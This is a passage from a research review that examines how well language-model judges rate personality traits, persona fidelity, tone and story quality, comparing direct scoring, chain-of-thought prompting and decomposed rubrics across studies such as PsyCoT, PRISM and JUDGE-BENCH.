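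Few results were good under either prompt. Di Cursi and colleagues looked at the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns a text to that class. Only 13 of 135 combinations of model, data set, trait and prompt reached 0.5 for both classes, 6 of the 75 with the short prompt and 7 of the 60 with the enriched one. Trait descriptions can shift a model's judgments substantially without any reasoning, so if a test adds descriptions and reasoning together, we can't tell which caused a change.

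### Recognizing who is speaking

A task with a known right answer avoids some of the uncertainty of self-reports. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models can identify a speaker, which they regard as a precondition for judging whether a line is in character. The model reads a line by a known character and a reply by an unknown one, then divides its confidence among four or five candidates. The 28,565 items come from novels, Chinese screenplays and educational videos. Zhou and colleagues kept only items for which the model Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability of 50% or less.

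Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with 68.8% correct, while 20 university students averaged 90.8%. The students answered only 50 of the items, all chosen because DeepSeek-R1 had been confidently wrong about them. Zhou and colleagues consider this a conservative comparison, but items that a model gets wrong may be easy for people, so the students' score on the full set could be higher or lower. Some items may also be faulty. In one published example, the list of candidates marks Tywin Lannister as the correct answer, but the explanation supports Tyrion.

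In another example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A reader would probably conclude that Ron is replying. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Ron a probability of 10% and Hermione 75%, on the grounds that the reply sounded cautious and logical. Its analysis of the style was reasonable, but it missed the conversational context, which was more informative.

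Every model in the main test had to analyze the dialogue step by step, so the results don't show whether reasoning is more accurate than answering immediately. Taking a majority vote over three or five runs hardly helped, presumably because the same misreadings recurred across runs. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on the novels from 35.9% to 46.3% for Qwen-max and from 43.3% to 54.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

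Zhou and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that reasoning models consistently do better. QwQ-32B, which its developers trained to reason, scored 54.0%, against 37.7% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's outputs reached only 41.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 41.7%, about the same as GPT-4o at 40.9%.

### Whether the text contains the answer

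Reasoning can't recover information that isn't in the text, so the weak results on interviews may reflect a poor match between the interviews and the self-reports, regardless of the prompt.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Even when Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues trained models on the participants' self-reports, the best correlation for any trait was 0.255. But 518 interviews are a small training set, and a larger one might have produced higher correlations.

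Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, examined whether interview transcripts contain the information a model needs to predict a person's decisions. They interviewed 46 adults and had GPT-5, a reasoning model, predict each person's answers to 25 moral and social dilemmas. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked 453 of the wrong predictions against the transcripts. For 85% of them, it found nothing that favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives. These results may not apply to traits, as the same transcripts did help GPT-5 identify people's self-reported Myers-Briggs types. But a similar check would show whether a trait score was wrong because the evidence was missing or because the model misread it.

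Other results, such as those of Wright and colleagues on brief open-ended text, suggest that text can contain more information about traits than these interviews did. Di Cursi and colleagues describe two further studies. Peters and colleagues (2024) had 600 people chat with GPT-4. Its trait scores correlated with self-reports at about 0.45 when it conducted a personality assessment and were least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the questions the model asks. Derner and colleagues (2024) collected letters from 155 Czech participants and found that human raters judged the writers' personalities better than GPT-4 did, so models may miss things that people notice.

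The interviews in Zhu, Jin and Coifman's study also contained some evidence about traits. With only the first 100 words, most trait correlations were below 0.06, but with the first 1,000 words they reached 0.219 for agreeableness and 0.214 for conscientiousness. Reasoning still didn't help with these two traits.

Self-reports are themselves an imperfect measure of personality. The 33 participants in the study by Matšenas and colleagues saw one profile based on a questionnaire and another that a model had inferred from a conversation. They rated both about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, with no significant difference on any trait. This is modest support for the model's profiles, since the sample was small and people tend to accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves.

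### Ratings by human observers

Observers' ratings may be a fairer target, because observers also have to infer traits from what a person says and does. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides such ratings for 646 people who recorded video interviews for a fictitious management traineeship. At least three trained raters scored each person on honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness after watching answers to questions designed to bring out those traits.

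The raters ranked people similarly, with reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.88, but their average ratings correlated with self-reports at only 0.22 to 0.42. A judge model that reproduced those ratings exactly would correlate with the self-reports at no more than 0.42. By that standard, the correlation of 0.25 for conscientiousness in the earlier interviews looks less like a complete failure, especially since those interviewers didn't ask questions aimed at particular traits.

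Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 score transcripts of 130 interviews. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference from the observers' ratings, was 0.638 for GPT-4 and 0.769 for DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 did better on extraversion and conscientiousness. These are different models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The error also depends both on how well a model ranks people and on whether its scores are too high or too low overall. Two of the video models that Zhang and colleagues trained had the same error as each other on each of the four traits, averaging 0.214, as would happen if both gave everyone the average score. GPT-4's error was about three times as large, so its scores must have been too high or too low overall, or too spread out, but it could still have ranked people fairly well.

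Two other 2026 studies compare judge models with human observers, but on texts written by language models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), three judge models and human experts rated 20 narratives for signs of ADHD. Their average ratings agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95, though the small sample leaves a wide margin of error (0.57 to 0.99). Contreras found that judge models' ratings of how verbose the chatbots were correlated more strongly with word count than human ratings did (0.87 versus 0.44).

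None of these three studies compares direct scoring with reasoning before rating, and no other 2026 study appears to do so against human observers' ratings of people's traits. Researchers could run this comparison on the interviews in *AVI-Personality* by giving the same model both kinds of prompt and reporting correlations with the observers' ratings as well as errors. Since the observers watched videos and the model would read transcripts, a few people should also rate the transcripts alone, to show how much of the observers' judgment the words can support.

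## Reasoning through named dimensions or questionnaire items

A prompt can break the question of how conscientious someone is into smaller questions for the judge model. For the woman who took over her sister's accounts, these might be whether she makes plans, whether she can be careless and whether she keeps working until things are done. The checklist, the missed invoices and the phone calls would then each help answer a different question, making it harder for the model to leave one of them out.

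*Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, makes the usual argument for judging each criterion separately, which is that a verdict on one criterion is simpler to obtain than a single score that weighs many dimensions at once. Separate verdicts may also limit the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences the rating of every quality. Psychologists described this effect in human raters a century ago, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judge models rate one criterion at a time to limit it.

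Splitting a judgment into smaller questions and asking for written reasons are separate changes to a prompt. A model can answer ten questions with just a number for each, or it can write a paragraph about each. The main tests on personality have split the judgment without having the model write out its reasons.

### Questionnaire items as reasoning steps

In *PsyCoT*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the items of a personality questionnaire as reasoning steps. They showed GPT-3.5 a person's writing and then, one turn at a time, statements from the 44-item Big Five Inventory, such as "The author is talkative". The model rated each statement from 1 to 5. After the eight to ten items for a trait, it decided whether the author was high or low in that trait, with its earlier ratings still in the conversation. Although the method's name refers to chain of thought, the researchers instructed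 the model not to explain its ratings.

The questionnaire's own scoring rules can also convert the ratings into a trait score. A rating *a* becomes 6 − *a* if the item describes the opposite of the trait, and the score is the average over all the items. In one published record, a student who is "sort of shy" writes about a happy first week at university. GPT-3.5 rated the nine agreeableness items 3, 3, 1, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 5. Reversing the four negative items gives 3, 3, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 5, with an average of 3.56. This is above the midpoint of 3, which is consistent with the model's choice of "high".

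In the same record, the model gave a 4 for forgiving others easily, although nothing in the essay concerns forgiveness. A smaller question is easier only if the text contains an answer. Otherwise, the model has to rely on a general impression, which the method is supposed to avoid.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 247 of the student essays that Ji and colleagues used, and on posts by 200 members of a personality forum. The forum members had stated their Myers-Briggs types, which put people into one of two categories on each of four dimensions. In the table, F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two categories, so it falls when a model favors one category too heavily.

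| Method | Essays, accuracy | Essays, F1 | Forum, accuracy | Forum, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 58.7 | 54.2 | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 57.6 | 53.1 | 72.5 | 61.1 |
| PsyCoT | 59.6 | 58.4 | 74.0 | 65.2 |
| Best trained classifier | 58.4 | 57.6 | 78.8 | 70.4 |

PsyCoT got only about 12 more of the 1,235 essay labels right than the direct prompt did. F1 rose more than accuracy because the method mostly made the answers less one-sided.

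The much larger gain on the forum posts, 18.4 points in accuracy, was over a direct prompt that did unusually badly there. Most of the forum members were introverted and "intuitive", and a model that gave everyone the most common label on each dimension would have been right 70.3% of the time. PsyCoT's accuracy was less than four points higher than that, although its F1 was much higher than such a model could achieve.

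The comparison with free-form reasoning is also weak. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often responded to "Let's think step by step" by asking what to start with, so the baseline that PsyCoT outperformed often contained no analysis.

Neuroticism was the exception on the essays, with PsyCoT reaching 56.7% accuracy and the direct prompt 61.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students wrote a lot about their worries, which led the model to give high ratings to items such as "worries a lot" and "is depressed, blue". If so, the ratings reflected a passing mood rather than a lasting trait. Adding items can't fix this, because the mood shifts nearly all of them in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out.

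Switching to a 20-item questionnaire lowered F1 on the essays from 58.4 to 57.4, and switching to a ten-item one lowered it to 54.7, barely above the direct prompt. Two items per trait were evidently too few. Rating all the items in a single reply, rather than over several turns, gave an F1 of 56.0.

Yang and colleagues think that seeing earlier ratings keeps the later ones consistent. The consistency could equally come from a halo effect, in which one early mistake spreads to the later ratings. Having the model rate each item in a fresh conversation would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they didn't do this.

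The PsyCoT paper also reports statistically significant gains on four of the five traits, but the table supporting this claim lists the direct prompt's F1 for openness as 59.46, while the main results list it as 49.11. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the one for neuroticism and would put the direct prompt ahead of PsyCoT. The significance test seems to compare repeated runs on the same essays. If so, it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on other people's writing.

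### Answering the items without reading the text

A model can fill in a personality questionnaire plausibly without knowing anything about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's apparent accuracy comes from such default answers. GPT-4 and three small open models completed a 60-item questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, first with the user's posts and then without them. The table shows some of the mean absolute errors on the five-point scale.

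| Model and trait | Items per prompt | With posts | Without posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, openness | One | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | One | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, openness | One | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Llama, agreeableness | All | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| Mistral, extraversion | All | 0.88 | 1.32 |

The posts helped GPT-4 a little and did not help Gemma. Llama and Mistral improved a lot because their default answers were very poor. Even with the posts, Llama's error for agreeableness was higher than Gemma's error without them (0.57).

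A good default answer can also hide large errors for unusual people. These Facebook users were mostly high in openness, with a median of 4.25. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter but 1.1 for the least open.

Di Cursi and colleagues criticize PsyCoT for making no such comparison. The criticism applies more to the forum posts than to the essays. Giving every essay writer the same label would be right only about half the time, so PsyCoT's 59.6% must reflect a little information from the text.

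In another test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each user's true trait scores instead of the posts. Only GPT-4 then answered the items convincingly for low, middling and high scorers, and only on extraversion and neuroticism. Models can therefore make errors when answering the items as well as when reading the text. The study used old and mostly small models, and it didn't include direct trait ratings, so it can't show whether using questionnaire items is better than asking for the trait itself.

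### Three questions about staying in character

Judge models often have to decide whether a chatbot's reply suits the character it is supposed to play, a quality that Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) call persona fidelity in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*. They argue that judge models overrate fluent, helpful replies that are out of character, and they propose a method called PRISM that asks about three dimensions separately. The dimensions are task framing (the goal or activity that the reply puts first), interpersonal stance (how the speaker relates to the other person) and linguistic style (wording and form of expression).

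For each dimension, the model chooses between three descriptions written for the persona in question. If the persona is highly agreeable, the aligned description of interpersonal stance is warm and accommodating, the contradictory one is blunt or hard-edged, and the indeterminate one is flat, mixed or generic. The model writes no analysis. PRISM instead reads off the log-probability *s* that the model assigns to each label *y* on dimension *d*, and rescales the three so that they add up to 1:

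q_d(y) = exp(s_d(y)) / Σ exp(s_d(y′))

The sum runs over the three labels. The fidelity score is the average probability of the aligned label over the three dimensions:

S = [q₁(aligned) + q₂(aligned) + q₃(aligned)] / 3

Suppose the judge model reads Sam's message about the broken lamp, and Sam's persona is highly agreeable. For interpersonal stance, the model gives the aligned label a probability of 0.64, the indeterminate label 0.12 and the contradictory label 0.04. The other 0.20 goes to replies that aren't labels. Dividing each label's probability by their total of 0.80 gives the middle row of the table. All these figures are invented.

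| Dimension | Aligned | Indeterminate | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task framing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Interpersonal stance | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Linguistic style | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The fidelity score is (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.65. Task framing lowers it, because most of the message deals with practical matters. Only the aligned column counts, so the score would be the same if the 0.40 and the 0.10 changed places. PRISM's final score therefore can't distinguish a bland reply from a hostile one, although the separate probabilities would.

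### Replies that are nearly in character

Li and colleagues tested PRISM on three sets of dialogues. Two of the sets use replies written for personas that are high or low in one Big Five trait. In the easy set, the researchers created a wrong case by keeping the reply and swapping the persona for its opposite, such as low openness for high openness.

The hard set pairs each correct case with two hard negatives, which are wrong cases that closely resemble correct ones. A hard negative replaces either the persona with one defined by a different trait, or the reply with one written for a different trait in the same situation. The third set, Social-Persona, uses characters such as Pinocchio and has one correct reply and three distractors for each dialogue.

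Some of the hard negatives may not be wrong. In one example, a friend congratulates the speaker on finishing a book. In the correct reply for a highly agreeable persona, the speaker thanks the friend warmly. In the supposedly wrong reply, written for an extravert, the speaker also thanks the friend and offers to take them out for dinner. A reader could find both replies agreeable, since people can be agreeable and extraverted at once. Three graduate students rated 50 groups of cases from each set. They rated the correct case above both wrong ones in 75% of the hard groups, and above the only wrong one in 98% of the easy groups.

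### A chain-of-thought prompt without the chain

Li and colleagues compared PRISM with a direct prompt that asks for a fidelity score from 1 to 5, and with a prompt they call chain-of-thought. The table shows pair accuracy for all six general-purpose models, with ties counted as half.

| Judge model | Social-Persona, direct | Social-Persona, "CoT" | Easy, direct | Easy, "CoT" | Hard, direct | Hard, "CoT" |
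|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 84.34 | 85.09 | 85.85 | 82.45 | 71.70 | 68.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 73.28 | 73.53 | 70.85 | 70.85 | 58.32 | 60.50 |
| Mistral | 81.19 | 86.53 | 64.15 | 65.75 | 57.50 | 57.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.68 | 87.36 | 88.55 | 88.45 | 67.35 | 69.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.50 | 93.56 | 98.50 | 98.50 | 78.90 | 79.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.65 | 93.39 | 97.44 | 96.93 | 76.98 | 77.18 |

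The chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy in 11 of the 18 comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. The mean change was +0.3 points, nearly all of it from Mistral's 5.3-point gain on Social-Persona. Without that gain, the mean would be +0.01.

On the easy set, Llama and GPT-5.4 each have exactly the same figures under both prompts on all three of the study's measures, which is suspicious. GPT-5.4 was almost perfect, so its scores may really not have changed. For Llama, a copying error seems more likely, because on the hard set the second prompt raised the share of groups in which it put the correct case first from 3.9% to 18.1%.

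The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to "briefly consider three behavioral dimensions" and describes them, but allows only a single integer as output, with no written reasoning. It is a score-only prompt with longer instructions, much like G-EVAL. Some of the newer models may have reasoned internally, but they could have done so under the direct prompt too. The table therefore shows that naming the dimensions made little difference on average, but not whether writing about them would have helped.

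### Where PRISM's gains come from

PRISM raised pair accuracy much more than the prompt that only named its dimensions. Its gain over direct scoring averaged 13.9 points across the three sets and the three open models that Li and colleagues used with it. On the hard set, Llama's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 75.9%. PRISM produces no prose, so a judge model can evidently improve a great deal without writing out any reasoning.

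It's less clear that splitting the judgment caused the improvement. The direct prompt gives whole numbers from 1 to 5, so cases often tie, while PRISM's probabilities almost never do. Ties matter most for strict group accuracy, which counts a group as correct only if the right case scores higher than every wrong one. Llama's 3.9% on the hard set is far below the 33% expected from ranking three cases at random, so ties must cause many of its failures.

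Each group in the easy set has one wrong case, so the share of ties is twice the difference between pair accuracy and strict group accuracy. For Qwen's direct scores, that share is 2 × (85.85 − 77.80), or 16.1%.

| Judge model | Direct, correct | Direct, tied | Direct, if every tie were correct | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 77.8 | 16.1 | 93.9 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.2 | 31.3 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
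| Mistral | 50.6 | 27.1 | 77.7 | 85.9 |

Even if every tie had been broken correctly, direct scoring would still have been 4 to 8 points behind PRISM, so ties explain part of the gain on this set but probably not all of it. Li and colleagues didn't test a direct score computed from the probabilities of all five numbers, which might also have ordered some of the untied pairs differently.

Combining three dimensions doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Li and colleagues also scored each dimension alone, and a single dimension usually did about as well as all three. Mistral reached 92% pair accuracy on Social-Persona with linguistic style alone, compared with 87% for the full method. On the hard set, the best single dimension was within about two points of the full method for every model.

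Like PRISM, the single-dimension scores have no ties and come from a concrete choice. "Warm or blunt?" is an easier question than "How consistent is this with the profile?", and it suits the easy set especially well because the wrong persona there is always the opposite of the right one. The benefit may come from describing the alternatives clearly. If so, an ordinary rating scale with a good description of each point might capture much of it.

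The results also don't show that PRISM makes a small model better than a strong one. Li and colleagues point out that Qwen with PRISM had a strict group accuracy of 68.2% on the hard set, against 46.6% for GPT-5.4. But when ties count as half, the scores are much closer, at 80.9% and 79.1%, and GPT-5.4 was ahead on the other two sets. Li and colleagues ran PRISM only on open models because it requires access to a model's probabilities.

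PRISM is also less useful for comparing replies across characters. When the study compared every correct reply on Social-Persona with every wrong one from any dialogue, Qwen's accuracy was 84.2% with PRISM and 83.3% with direct scoring. Mistral's was 78.9% with PRISM, 78.2% with direct scoring, and 83.9% with the prompt that named the dimensions. A score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing for Pinocchio as for another character, so PRISM is better suited to choosing the best of several replies than to applying one cutoff across characters.

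The separate probabilities might still help show what is wrong with a reply. In a check on 450 replies, human annotators had also marked PRISM's lowest-scoring dimension as out of character in 63% to 75% of cases, depending on the set. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the annotators marked two or three dimensions for the same reply, because a random guess would often be right in those cases.

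### When splitting a judgment makes it worse

Dividing a rubric into smaller questions can move a judge model further from human raters. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, had five models grade 235 persuasive essays by school students, using either the original rubric or a version that another model had divided into weighted sub-criteria. Every model had a larger error with the divided rubric, and the average rose from 0.129 to 0.156. These errors are normalized so that tasks with different scoring scales can be compared. On another task, grading how far a chatbot had complied with harmful requests, the divided rubric more than doubled the average error, from 0.119 to 0.257.

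The result differed for biology answers, which experts had graded against lists of up to 22 required points. Checking each point separately reduced the error for the three smaller models, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.263 to 0.155), but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues think smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt.

The human raters' method may also matter. The essay graders gave one overall score, while the biology experts went through a list. If splitting a rating into parts works best when the reference rating is a sum of parts, it should suit self-reports, which are averages of questionnaire items, better than readers' impressions of warmth. This is a guess, because the essay and biology tasks also differ in many other ways. The weights for the essay sub-criteria, which came from artificial examples, may also have been poor.

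The complexity and presentation of criteria matter as well as their number. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that, in essay scoring and instruction following, models agreed more with people when the rubric included representative examples and context, and tended to agree less when individual criteria became more complex. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), summarizing work on such rubric changes, adds that calling the model separately for each criterion tends to help. A prompt with 30 subtle facets of extraversion could therefore do worse than one with five plain questions.

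### Structured reasoning in mathematics grading

The closest evidence comparing free-form and structured reasoning when the model writes an analysis comes from mathematics. *Rethinking LLM Judges* tested judge models on two sets of competition problems with human-graded solutions. Unconstrained chain of thought often made the grading less consistent and didn't significantly change its agreement with the human grades. Structured reasoning recovered that agreement and often improved on scoring with no reasoning. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

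Elaborate procedures, including G-EVAL and debates between models, consistently did worse than simpler ones. The most reliable method was a single prompt that had the model compare the student's solution with a reference answer. It was among the top three for all five models and the best for three.

A follow-up, *Mixture of Graders*, compared 13 grading strategies and found that the strategy that turned out best for a given problem differed from the best overall strategy 76% of the time. Chance alone could explain that figure, because 13 equally good strategies would produce a difference about 92% of the time. But a small model trained to pick a strategy for each problem reduced squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy, so the best strategy for a problem was partly predictable.

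These findings may not apply to personality, because there is no reference solution for how warm Sam's message is. The nearest equivalent would be a few example messages that people have rated, so that the model can judge whether Sam's is warmer than a typical 3 and cooler than a typical 5.

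## Tone, emotion and the pull of prior assumptions

Examples that people have rated can help a judge model only if the model uses them. Suppose everyone in an office writes short emails, and the staff rate "Got it, will send Friday" a 4 for warmth. A judge model that associates short emails with coldness gives it a 2. Asked to write an analysis first, it notes that the email has no greeting, no thanks and only five words, and gives it a 2 again. These remarks are accurate, but treating them as signs of coldness relies on the same assumption about short emails, so they add no information about how this staff would rate it. A longer analysis would only make the 2 look better supported.

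A model's priors are its assumptions before it sees any evidence about the raters. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that large models have priors for lines of reasoning as well as for labels. If so, asking a model for an analysis mostly produces a familiar argument for a label its priors already favor.

### Examples with scrambled labels and reasons

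Chochlakis and colleagues tested this by having models label texts for emotions, such as anger, joy and surprise, and for moral foundations, which are broad moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. In both tasks, a text could have several labels. Six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families each labeled 100 texts per task. The prompt contained labeled examples, either alone or with reasoning that an expert had written for each one. When the examples included reasoning, the model also wrote its own before labeling a new text.

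Adding the reasoning did not improve the moral labels. On emotions, the smallest model improved greatly and the best models hardly at all.

To find out why, the researchers scrambled the examples:

1. The model labels the 100 texts after reading 15 examples in which the text, reasoning and labels belong together.
2. The researchers pair each example text with reasoning and labels drawn at random from other examples. The model labels the same 100 texts again. The examples no longer show how people label such texts, so these predictions represent the model's prior.
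3. The researchers measure how closely the first predictions match the prior predictions and how closely they match the human labels.

One of their measures, the Jaccard score, divides the number of labels two sets share by the number that appear in either set. Suppose a model labels a comment as anger and sadness in both rounds, while people labeled it only as sadness. The model's first prediction has a similarity of 1 to its prior and 1/2 to the human label.

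The Llama 3 and GPT models' predictions were notably closer to their priors than to the human labels. The reverse was usually true of the less capable models, whose predictions also changed more when the reasoning was scrambled.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could match its own prior better than the human labels even if it had learned something from the examples. Two runs of the same model share many mistakes, and the human labels are noisy. A check with a second expert is more convincing. Scrambling only the labels changed the predictions about as little as replacing one expert's valid reasoning with another's, so the models evidently made little use of which labels went with which example.

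The result also supports a narrower claim than the one about the office emails. In both rounds the model read the text it had to label, so its "prior" is its usual way of reading such texts. The experiment shows that examples and reasons did little to change that reading, not that the model's own analysis found nothing in the text.

The two experts also checked whether each piece of generated reasoning was relevant and plausible, and whether the labels followed from it.

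| Model and examples | Task | Reasonable reasoning | Labels follow from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, intact | Moral foundations | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini, intact | Emotions | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B, intact | Moral foundations | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B, intact | Emotions | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini, scrambled | Moral foundations | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini, scrambled | Emotions | 89% | 94% |

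GPT-4o mini wrote plausible reasoning for most texts, even after reading examples that paired texts with unrelated reasons. But the models routinely missed sarcasm, and the experts could rate an analysis as reasonable even when it wrongly took a sarcastic remark literally.

With 100 texts per task, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from reasoning. The models are also old, and the researchers ran the open ones in compressed form. A newer model might make better use of examples.

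*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a more recent paper on a different question, fits the idea that a model's verdict is often settled early. It estimates, after each step of a response's reasoning, how likely the response is to end in the right answer. Thinking mode improved performance mainly by producing more responses that were likely to succeed from the first step (61%, up from 24%), rather than by correcting responses midway. The researchers also gave a small Qwen3 model 100 anecdotes that call for a moral judgment. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, most of the model's reasoning made no real difference to the outcome.

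### Toxicity and conversation in JUDGE-BENCH

A much broader comparison gives mixed results. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 data sets with human judgments on subjects ranging from grammar to recipes. They tested nine models with and without chain of thought, using the human raters' instructions where possible. For the version without chain of thought, they told the models not to explain their answers and cut off replies after 5 or 25 tokens, which left little room for unrequested reasoning.

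The table shows results for the three strongest of the models tested both with and without chain of thought. The last row is a contrasting task, and the other rows are the tasks closest to tone and conversation. The figures for toxicity and instruction following are kappas. The rest are Spearman correlations, which compare how two sets of scores rank the texts. Each cell gives the figure without chain of thought first.

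| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or manipulative user prompts (ToxicChat) | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| Plausible reply on the phone (Switchboard) | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.59 → 0.53 |
| Plausible reply in writing (Dailydialog) | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.56 |
| Reply quality (Topical Chat) | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.17 → 0.11 |
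| Reply quality (Persona Chat) | 0.22 → 0.20 | −0.02 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| Following instructions (LLMBar, adversarial) | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.92 | 0.29 → 0.32 |

On the five conversational tasks, agreement fell in 10 of the 15 comparisons, rose in four and stayed the same in one. Most of the changes were small, and four of the five tasks have only 60 or 100 items, so many of the changes could be due to chance.

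On ToxicChat, which is much larger, with 5,654 items, GPT-4o's average kappa fell from 0.49 to 0.42 with chain of thought. Each average combines one kappa for toxicity and one for attempts to trick a chatbot into unsafe behavior. Judging by the spread that Bavaresco and colleagues report, chain of thought lowered the higher kappa by at least 0.25 and raised the lower one by at least 0.1. They don't say which kappa was which, so the fall in the average is weak evidence about toxicity ratings.

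The largest gain was on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the judge model has to pick which of two replies follows an instruction and the wrong reply is designed to fool it. Checking a reply against an instruction has definite steps, like the mathematics problems on which chain of thought does well. But five of the six weaker models did worse with chain of thought on this part of LLMBar.

The yes-or-no questions about the Topical Chat replies seem to be an exception, with GPT-4o's average kappa rising from 0.05 to 0.57, but kappa is very unstable when nearly every item has the same label. If 59 of 60 replies are understandable, a model that approves all 60 has a kappa of 0, while a model that rejects only the bad one has a kappa of 1. The spread of the figures suggests that something like this happened, with kappa reaching about 1 on one of the two questions and staying near 0.1 on the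 other.

Two features of the study could have affected the comparison. Bavaresco and colleagues ran the commercial models with the direct prompt in June 2024 and with chain of thought between October and December, and the models may have changed in between. They also replaced unusable replies with random judgments. This alone would lower agreement for a weak model that wrote at length without reaching a verdict, and it might help explain why Mixtral-8x7B's agreement fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Switchboard.

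### One kind of story in 59 of 60 pairs

A judge that agrees with people on one set of texts may not agree with them on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a judge on short stories, using a scale that covers authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The "reasoning" in the title refers to the models that wrote the stories. For each of 60 pairs, a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and an ordinary model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3) wrote one story each from the same premise.

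To choose the judge, the researchers tried several models and prompts on older stories that people had already rated. For each of the five qualities, they kept the model and prompt whose scores best matched the human ones. The combined judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.646 with the human ratings. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same stories to pick the models and prompts and to evaluate the combined judge.

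Seven students of English and psychology then read the 60 new pairs without knowing which model had written which story. They gave 55.2% of their overall votes to the reasoning models' stories. The judge, which scored each story separately, gave the reasoning model's story the higher average in 59 of the 60 pairs.

This contrast alone doesn't prove that the judge was biased. If every GPT-5 story were slightly better than its rival, a perfectly consistent judge would choose GPT-5 every time, while readers with varied tastes might choose it 60% of the time, as these readers did. The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence of bias. Readers gave DeepSeek-R1's stories only 42.9% of their votes, yet the judge preferred them in 19 of 20 pairs. In one of those pairs, all seven readers chose DeepSeek-V3's story, and one complained that DeepSeek-R1's "takes too long to reach the prompt".

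The judge may have been responding partly to style. It gave much higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score), and GPT-5 writes shorter sentences than GPT-4o. Readers also tended to prefer the GPT-5 stories with shorter sentences, so the judge's preference isn't purely a mistake. Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek result, because the two DeepSeek models write sentences of about the same length.

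One version of the judge used chain of thought. Results in an appendix let us compare it directly with the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, given the same number of examples but no chain of thought. The first six rows show correlations with people's judgments of the older stories, and the rest show verdicts on the new ones.

| | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.561 | 0.499 |
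| Emotional effect | 0.702 | 0.627 |
| Empathy | 0.671 | 0.658 |
| Engagement | 0.387 | 0.356 |
| Narrative complexity | 0.568 | 0.664 |
| Average correlation | 0.578 | 0.561 |
| Ties, out of 300 comparisons | 53 | 75 |
| Reasoning model's story scored higher | 244 | 195 |
| Ordinary model's story scored higher | 3 | 30 |
| Preference for reasoning models, ties split evenly | 90.2% | 77.5% |

Chain of thought lowered the correlation for four qualities and raised it for narrative complexity, where it produced the best result of any version. With fewer than 80 stories, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

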